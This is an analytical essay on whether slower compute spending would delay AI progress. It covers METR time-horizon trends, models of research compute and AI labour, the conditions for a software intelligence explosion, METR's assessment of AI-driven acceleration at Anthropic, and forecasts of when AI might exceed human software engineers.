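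They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels.

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text. Developers with more compute normally increase both model size and the amount of text. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have produced each model's error in predicting text. This adjustment raised the R-squared to 0.949.

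The relationship between effective compute and time horizon held reasonably well as compute increased about 10,000-fold, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also doesn't show whether more experimental compute leads to better software, because models within a family share the same software.

### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. For later years, they assumed that compute would keep growing at the rate forecast for 2029 to 2030. They also assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

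| Milestone | Version of the model | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | Main | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | Main | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | Main | about 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success | Diminishing returns | 7 years |

A compute slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon reaches a given length two doublings after the 50% horizon, or 14 months later at the old pace. If compute growth has fallen to a third of its old rate, those two doublings take 42 months, which adds 28 months to the delay.

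The dates in this forecast are already outdated, because OpenAI has since raised its spending plan and the best models are ahead of the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. At the pace of late 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in 2027, before compute slows in their scenario, so the delays would mainly affect longer tasks and higher success rates. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario illustrative and provide an online calculator that converts other compute paths into time horizons.

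### Diminishing returns and human researchers

The flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models may mean that extra compute lengthens the time horizon less as models grow. At an ε of 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. If ε fell to 0.3, that multiple would rise to ten.

Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which ε can change with compute. In this version, ε declined as compute grew, and R-squared was 0.972, up from 0.949 in the main model. The delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They therefore regard the main model's delays as minimums if returns diminish and maximums if returns increase.

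The improved fit is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because a more flexible curve always fits the same data at least as well. Growth in time horizons has also sped up since 2024, whereas steady compute growth would have produced slower and slower growth in time horizons if ε were falling.

Adding human researchers makes the model more realistic, but it then fits the past less well. In this version, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same constants, it implies time horizons should have doubled every 9.8 months, compared with 7.9 months in the main model and seven in METR's data. The gap could come from an ε that is too low, or from inputs that neither version counts, such as better training data.

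### What two steady trends can show

If two quantities each grow at a constant rate, the ratio between their growth rates is also constant, even if neither affects the other. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year while its time horizons grew about 3.3-fold, a ratio of 2.5 on a logarithmic scale. The claim that halving the growth of staff would halve the growth of time horizons fits the data as well as the same claim about compute does.

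The causal claim about compute therefore comes from the model's equations, and the two trends only determine the size of the effect. The conclusion follows if better methods come from experiments and compute limits those experiments, but critics dispute these assumptions.

The same assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, so Whitfill and colleagues limit their forecast to the period before any explosion. The forecast is therefore not evidence that compute will prevent one.

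The assumption of steady growth is less well supported than it was in 2025. When METR recalculated the series with its newer tasks, a straight line fitted slightly less well, and growth has been much faster since 2024.

### Does the growth of 2026 fit?

A change in one of the trends tests the model better than more years of steady growth. The time horizon trend has now changed, with METR's November 2026 results reportedly giving a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. If the old relationship between research compute and the time horizon still held, research compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year.

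The available figures are all lower. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that its spending on training, research and internal use grew faster, about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The table converts both growth rates into compute growth using the usual 30% gain in compute per dollar.

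| Measure | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute, long-run trend | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2025 | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months |
| Anthropic's total compute | 5.2-fold | 5.0 months |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use | 6.4-fold | 4.5 months |
| Growth needed to match METR's result | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

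Compute growth at Anthropic's research rate would account for about 60% of the speed-up from a seven-month doubling time to 3.6 months, but that share is probably too high. The research figure includes employees' own use of Claude, and chip rental prices rose in 2026, so a dollar may not have bought 30% more compute. The 3.6-month doubling time is also uncertain, because METR changed its tasks again for the November results, which Kinniment and colleagues presented under a title that describes these capabilities as "harder to measure".

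The timing is also a problem for the model. Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when OpenAI led the field, but OpenAI's research compute seems to have stayed close to its earlier trend. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since, at about 2.5-fold a year. Developers need time to install chips and train models, so the surge could have sped up progress in 2024 and 2025. But progress should then have slowed by late 2026, and it did not.

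The model also doesn't easily explain a year in which capabilities rose while training runs stayed about the same size. Suppose a developer's research compute grows fourfold, from 100 units to 400, but its largest training run stays at 20 units, so experimental compute rises from 80 units to 380. With the estimated constants, the horizon should double about every 12 months, compared with every seven if training compute had also grown fourfold. The actual horizon doubled much faster. Experiments may be more productive than the model assumes, or the gains may have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which older records of training compute largely omit.

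### Did research compute or AI labour speed up Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) very tentatively attributed most of the company's acceleration to its use of AI in research. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If METR is right, Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out the most important recent change.

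Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research compute deserves more of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. AI's estimated share of the acceleration falls below half once the growth in research compute is counted.

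Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the same acceleration as evidence against a strict compute limit. He says the pace of progress roughly doubled when growth in research labour sped up, even though compute growth did not accelerate. If compute were the only limit, the extra labour should have made little difference.

The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic's research compute grew unusually fast. Anthropic's accounts support Tadepalli's position, because spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year while the total compute bill grew 3.8-fold. But some of the research and internal spending paid for AI systems to do research work, so the accounts cannot fully separate compute for experiments from AI labour.

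Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will limit research more later on, especially if many new methods work only in larger training runs. Slower compute growth could then slow progress more than the events of 2026 suggest. But if software progress doesn't depend on compute at all, then with training compute growing fivefold a year and ε still at 0.454, training compute would account for about a third of the horizon's current growth. Halving the growth rate of training compute would then slow progress by only 16%.

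### When the gains from reinforcement learning run out

Progress could also slow while total compute keeps growing at its present rate, if developers run out of ways to shift compute to better uses. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of training compute, and its compute grows 40-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share would reach 10% after one year and 100% after two, so its growth would have to slow towards that of total training compute long before the end of the second year.

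This is the reasoning behind the early-2026 forecast that the doubling time will return to about seven months. Even then, the earlier gains would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce nearly seven doublings, compared with between three and four at the older pace, so time horizons would still be about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

The fast growth is itself some evidence that capability depends less on total compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume, because developers achieved it by using compute more productively, without increasing the total much faster than before. Another such shift could have the same effect, but nobody can plan when it will happen.

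Epoch AI's study of the acceleration supports the link with reasoning models. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted these three best overall, though several other accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI can't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time.

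Anthropic's later acceleration may have the same cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was visible in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once by a similar factor, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The data are sparse, but if this is right, progress in 2026 may depend less on AI assistance than METR concluded and more on reinforcement learning, whose gains could run out.

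Ord makes a more tentative prediction in the discussion with Tremlett. He doubts that the recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can continue, so he suspects developers will return to pre-training for some of their improvements. Once they have found the best mix of the three methods, he thinks the future might resemble a mixture of 2025 and the years from 2022 to 2024. If that means averaging the growth rates for doubling times of 3.5 and seven months, the horizon would double about every 4.7 months.

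An unusually large training run could also make recent progress look more durable than it is. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that part of Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability may have come from an increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating, though he stresses that Mythos is a single data point. METR's later results make a one-off jump less likely, but the training compute of the newest models is unknown.

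### How much later would long tasks become possible?

The effect of a slowdown depends on when it starts and how much further AI has to progress. The table below starts from the 16-hour horizon of May 2026 and shows when AI would complete half of all tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Path | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months throughout | May 2027 | June 2028 |
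| Compute growth halves from 2028 | May 2027 | December 2028 |
| Research spending stops growing from 2028 | May 2027 | April 2030 |
| Gains from reinforcement learning fade in 2027 | October 2027 | November 2029 |
| Those gains fade in 2027 and compute growth halves from 2028 | October 2027 | September 2031 |

The doubling time returns to seven months when the gains from reinforcement learning fade, and the horizon grows at a fifth of its previous rate when spending stops growing. In the table, a compute slowdown reduces progress immediately and in full proportion, which exaggerates the delay if software progress responds slowly or depends on more than compute.

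At the current pace of progress, a spending slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect the working-month milestone, and halving compute growth would delay the working-year milestone by only about six months. That delay would grow to nearly two years if the faster progress has already ended, because more doublings would then remain and each would take longer.

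## Could AI that does AI research replace growth in spending?

AI that does AI research could probably make up for part of a slowdown in spending, and perhaps for all of it at first. To replace spending growth permanently, AI research would have to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has observed that. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the speedup to AI, but the company's compute spending was also growing about fourfold a year.

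### The feedback loop and its threshold

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which make later systems smarter or cheaper to run. The developer can then run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they find the next improvements sooner. Proponents also expect AI to speed up research well before it can do all of it, according to Anson Ho in an essay for Epoch AI. In their view, the loop reaches full speed only when people no longer slow it down.

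New methods also get harder to find as software improves, which works against the loop. Researchers describe the balance with a number called the returns to software R&D, or r. If a developer doubles its total research effort to date, its software becomes 2^r times as efficient. Doubling efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times the total effort, which is four times at r = 0.5, twice at r = 1 and 1.41 times at r = 2.

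Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling then comes sooner if it takes less than twice the total effort, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The table below assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
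| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume software improves only threefold a year. Using Ho's guess of tenfold would raise the estimates and make an explosion look much more likely.

However, r may also overstate researchers' contribution, because it is based on measured software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR introduced in July 2026 as a model of whether the feedback could sustain itself, compares that progress to the Solow residual, the growth that other inputs don't explain. If some of the progress came from larger training runs or expensive data, additional researchers could not reproduce it on their own.

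### Why more researchers may not be enough

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips for research, and a realistic test of a new training method takes 1,000 of them for a week. The developer can run 50 tests a week, whether 500 or 5,000 researchers propose them. More researchers can still help by choosing better tests, writing faster code or stopping failed runs early, but each one adds less than the one before.

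Smaller tests save compute but can be misleading. Ho gives the example of reasoning training, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but probably matters a great deal for GPT-5.

Tadepalli's formula accounts for this limit by making software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55), while tripling both makes it three times as fast. With research compute fixed, doubling the AI workforce increases research effort only 1.46-fold, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.82 (1 / 0.55). Even at r = 2, the second and third doublings take 11.6 and 11.2 months, only slightly less than the first.

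Whether r is that high depends on how fast software has improved. If OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year and its research compute 3.3-fold, then by this formula its research effort grew about 2.2-fold a year. r is then the logarithm of yearly software progress divided by the logarithm of 2.2.

| Past software progress per year | r | 0.55 × r | Progress with research compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
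| 2.5-fold | 1.15 | 0.63 | slows down |
| 3-fold | 1.38 | 0.76 | slows down |
| 6-fold | 2.25 | 1.24 | speeds up |
| 10-fold | 2.89 | 1.59 | speeds up |

All four values of r are above 1, so each would lead to an explosion if research needed only labour. If compute also limits research, the threshold for an explosion is software progress of a little over fourfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

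Some efficiency improvements help more in larger training runs, which makes an explosion less likely. Forethought estimates that if training runs had stayed small, efficiency would have grown only about half as much since 2017 on a logarithmic scale. Halving r would lower even the bottom row of the table to 0.80, below the threshold. This correction may be too large, because the experiments behind it did not cover better data or post-training. Ho suggests that better training environments for reinforcement learning might be enough for an explosion, although their benefits could also depend on scale.

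After weighing these considerations in early 2026, Ho thought an explosion was less likely than he had before. He estimated that if AI automates AI research, there is about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

Tadepalli's formula may also overstate the effect of labour, since it implies that a thousand times as many researchers could make progress 45 times as fast without any more chips. Ho and Whitfill say that experts disagree wildly about how much a fixed supply of chips would limit such gains.

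### How much research AI already does

People still direct most AI research at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company published an index of how much of this work its model Claude does, and found that Claude "leads" 26%, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude at least does large chunks under close direction. It is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

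Over 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That is nearly six for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. The agents run on chips, so on a fixed budget, adding more would leave less compute for experiments unless they became cheaper to run.

Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes. In informal polls in October, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and an individual's productivity gain is not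 the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a smaller claim, that of fourfold productivity. On one straightforward reading, this means that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

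Even if AI really made researchers four times as productive, progress would not be four times as fast. METR (2026) guesses in a July note that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research and development as a whole, because research also needs compute. Tadepalli's formula gives the same result (3.5^0.55 = 2.0).

Naam's doubts about benchmarks apply to research too, because OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. If AI mainly speeds up coding, people may soon spend most of their time deciding what to test and interpreting the results, so further gains in coding would add little.

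### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Besides using staff polls, METR interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, and figures for training compute and spending on AI agents, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models.

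Before seeing the evidence, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising. METR explains that such an acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

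Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out some models. Almost every version still gave a figure of around two, according to 80,000 Hours.

Ord attributes part of the acceleration in the scores to the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos. A larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part of its analysis that Anthropic did not redact.

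METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ord could still be right, because one large training run can raise scores at a particular moment even if training compute does not grow faster over the long run.

METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, partly because it began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours on its own. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it lasted. One employee said AI had led to promising new directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

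The timing alone is weak evidence, since Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning in the same months. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the situation a year later.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

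METR could have overestimated or underestimated the speed-up. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, and the index favours tasks with checkable answers. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated real-world gains. For example, mathematics scores have barely accelerated, even though AI has helped to solve famous problems.

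METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic may have had enough compute partly because of how much it was spending, so the finding does not show that progress would continue if spending stopped growing.

### AI labour or the compute it uses?

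METR found an acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic could also have increased the compute it used for experiments. Tadepalli tested METR's finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it. He became convinced that the acceleration was real, but he disagrees with METR about its cause.

Tadepalli argues that faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes additional research compute more valuable. In his formula, the benefit of another unit of research compute is proportional to (labour / research compute)^0.55. If AI triples labour, another unit adds 1.8 times as much software progress as before, and this benefit returns to its old level only when research compute has also tripled. A developer that considered its old compute budget about right therefore has good reason to triple it.

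Tripling both labour and research compute makes software progress three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% includes both AI labour and the extra compute it made worthwhile, AI labour alone accounts for 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%). This is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

It is less clear that Anthropic had bought that much extra research compute by October. Its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its total compute spending had grown about fourfold a year over a longer period. This implies only 25% more research compute than the trend would have given, which would make software progress 11% faster (1.25^0.45). However, the accounts stop in June, four months before METR's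 estimate, and research compute may have grown more slowly than total compute in earlier years.

Given the public figures, Tadepalli's argument is therefore more convincing about what AI will lead developers to buy than about what had already happened at Anthropic. If the money runs out, the developer keeps only the gain from labour, even if one credits AI with the whole effect because its help was the reason to buy the compute.

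### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speedup must plausibly come from AI's role in research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

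In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that it had not reached this threshold. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes a private version of the report that called exceeding a factor of two "plausible", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

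Anthropic has since come closer to METR's view. In early November, it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the company said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Anthropic's statement supports METR's finding on speed more than METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. The threshold requires only a plausible link to AI, so Anthropic could cross it even if much of the acceleration came from extra experiments.

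### How much of a slowdown could AI offset?

To compare AI labour with spending, suppose that past progress totals 100, half from larger training runs and half from better software. The table below uses Tadepalli's formula for software. When spending stops growing, training compute still grows at about a fifth of its old rate because chips keep getting cheaper.

| Situation | From larger training runs | From better software | Total |
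|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helped much | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI triples research labour | 50 | 91 | 141 |
| Labour and research compute both triple | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| AI triples labour, but spending stops growing | 10 | 91 | 101 |

The second row matches Ord's figure of 1.4, and the third is close to METR's estimate. If only research labour increased, doubling total progress would take about seven times as much of it. A measured doubling could therefore come from a moderate AI uplift and far more research compute, or from a very large uplift with little extra compute.

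In the last row, tripled research labour makes up for spending that stops growing entirely, but only at first. As ideas get harder to find, labour would have to grow about elevenfold a year to maintain the same pace of progress. If software had been improving threefold a year before AI helped, it would now improve about 7.5-fold a year, and an AI workforce that grew at the same rate would fall somewhat short. If software had been improving tenfold a year, the workforce would grow faster than necessary, and progress would accelerate.

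METR's findings weaken the simplest form of the spending argument. If progress can double without faster growth in training compute, a slowdown in the largest training runs would not necessarily slow capability gains by the same proportion. Tadepalli replies that progress still depends on research compute, because developers need more experiments to get the full benefit of AI researchers. Training compute also still matters, because some new methods are fully effective only in larger runs.

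The clearest test would be whether a developer's software progress still accelerated when its research compute stayed flat and its use of AI researchers kept growing. If it did, AI labour would be replacing spending growth. Anthropic has proposed that developers track how much compute they devote to AI research and how much of the research AI leads. If several developers published both figures, outsiders could look for such a case.

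## When would AI exceed all human software engineers?

If AI keeps improving at its late-2026 pace, by about the start of 2029 it will complete four in five software tasks that take an engineer a year. Some forecasters expect it to replace the engineers at a leading AI company in 2027 or 2028. But AI does much worse on the daily work at such companies than on benchmarks, and there is little public evidence that it can do even one ordinary engineer's whole job.

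### Four claims in one forecast

People who predict that AI will "exceed" engineers may mean quite different things, and each would need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most code | The share of a company's finished code that AI wrote | True at Anthropic, by its own account |
| AI does an average engineer's whole job | For months, AI handles everything that reaches an ordinary engineer, and the software stays as good | Not shown |
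| AI beats the best engineer at every task | AI wins comparisons with leading specialists in every kind of engineering work | Not shown |
| AI does the work more cheaply | Each accepted result costs less than an engineer's, including failed attempts and checking | True of many short tasks |

Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). That is weak evidence that AI can do the whole job, because engineers also decide what to build, test it and fix it. If an engineer spent 40% of the day writing code and AI did that part instantly, the engineer would get 1.67 times as much done (1 / 0.6), because the other 60% would take as long as before. To make the engineer 20 times as productive, AI would have to do 95% of the work instantly.

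Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The sample is small, and the researchers were choosing an assistant. They still set the tasks and judged the results, work that is also part of a mid-career engineer's job.

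Using AI this heavily is expensive. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In October, the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so a company paying list prices for that much use would need the agents to do the work of two and a half engineers to break even. AI's growing role in software work is therefore also a fast-growing use of compute.

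The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone that doesn't exactly match any of the four claims. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI for which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company might make that choice even if its best engineers were still better at some tasks, because thousands of agents produce code faster than its staff could alone. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive well before AI that beats the best engineer at every task.

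### What forecasters expect

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, according to Observer. That puts the deadline between July 2026 and January 2027. In September, Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. This suggests that the forecast was too early, although the figure covers more than software engineering.

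The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In February 2026, its researchers judged that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, between 2029 and 2032. Their dates then moved earlier. In spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update gave these dates:

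| Forecaster | Median for an Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 | October 2070 |

The most recent change followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so exceed every software engineer in the fullest sense.

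The new dates come from several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full AI Futures model, matched to METR's estimate of AI's present effect | February 2027 |
| Recent pace continues, measured by AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI uplift comes with each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does | Late 2027 |
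| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of those data. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR as saying that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Before the report, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

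These forecasts also depend on compute growth. The full model ties each coding milestone to a level of effective compute, so slower compute growth would delay the milestones. The simpler methods extend trends from a period when Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year, so they assume that such growth continues. That assumption is fairly safe for dates in 2027, because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The August forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down much.

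The less certain assumption is that AI itself caused the recent speed-up. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. They leave open how much came from AI. If spending caused most of the speed-up, AI research speeds up progress less than the November forecasts assume, and a slowdown in funding would slow progress more.

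OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target doesn't indicate how likely OpenAI thinks success is. The company met its previous target on time when it announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

Other observers expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. An earlier essay published by Redwood Research gave about a 6% chance that Anthropic's "powerful AI", a broader milestone, would arrive by early 2027. The long tails in the August table also allow for a funding slowdown. Someone who thinks an Automated Coder might not exist in 2050 must expect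 the present trend to break.

### A forecast from engineers' productivity

Lifland and colleagues also offer a simple way to date an Automated Coder. They start with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

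In August, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table below changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
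| Present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, the bottom of that range | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The present uplift from AI matters most, and it is hard to measure. METR thinks its study underestimated it because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their gains from AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make a team 1.67 times as productive. That is close to a private estimate of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues cite for AI research labour as a whole.

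Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 is earlier than this calculation suggests. He and his colleagues expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially as AI takes over more coding work. They also use methods based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates.

### How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Most forecasters have expected slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. On a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI passed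 that mark in April 2026.

Company leaders, by contrast, predicted progress slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18. If the same rule applies to Amodei's forecast for engineers, his window of six to 12 months becomes six to 36 months, ending in January 2029.

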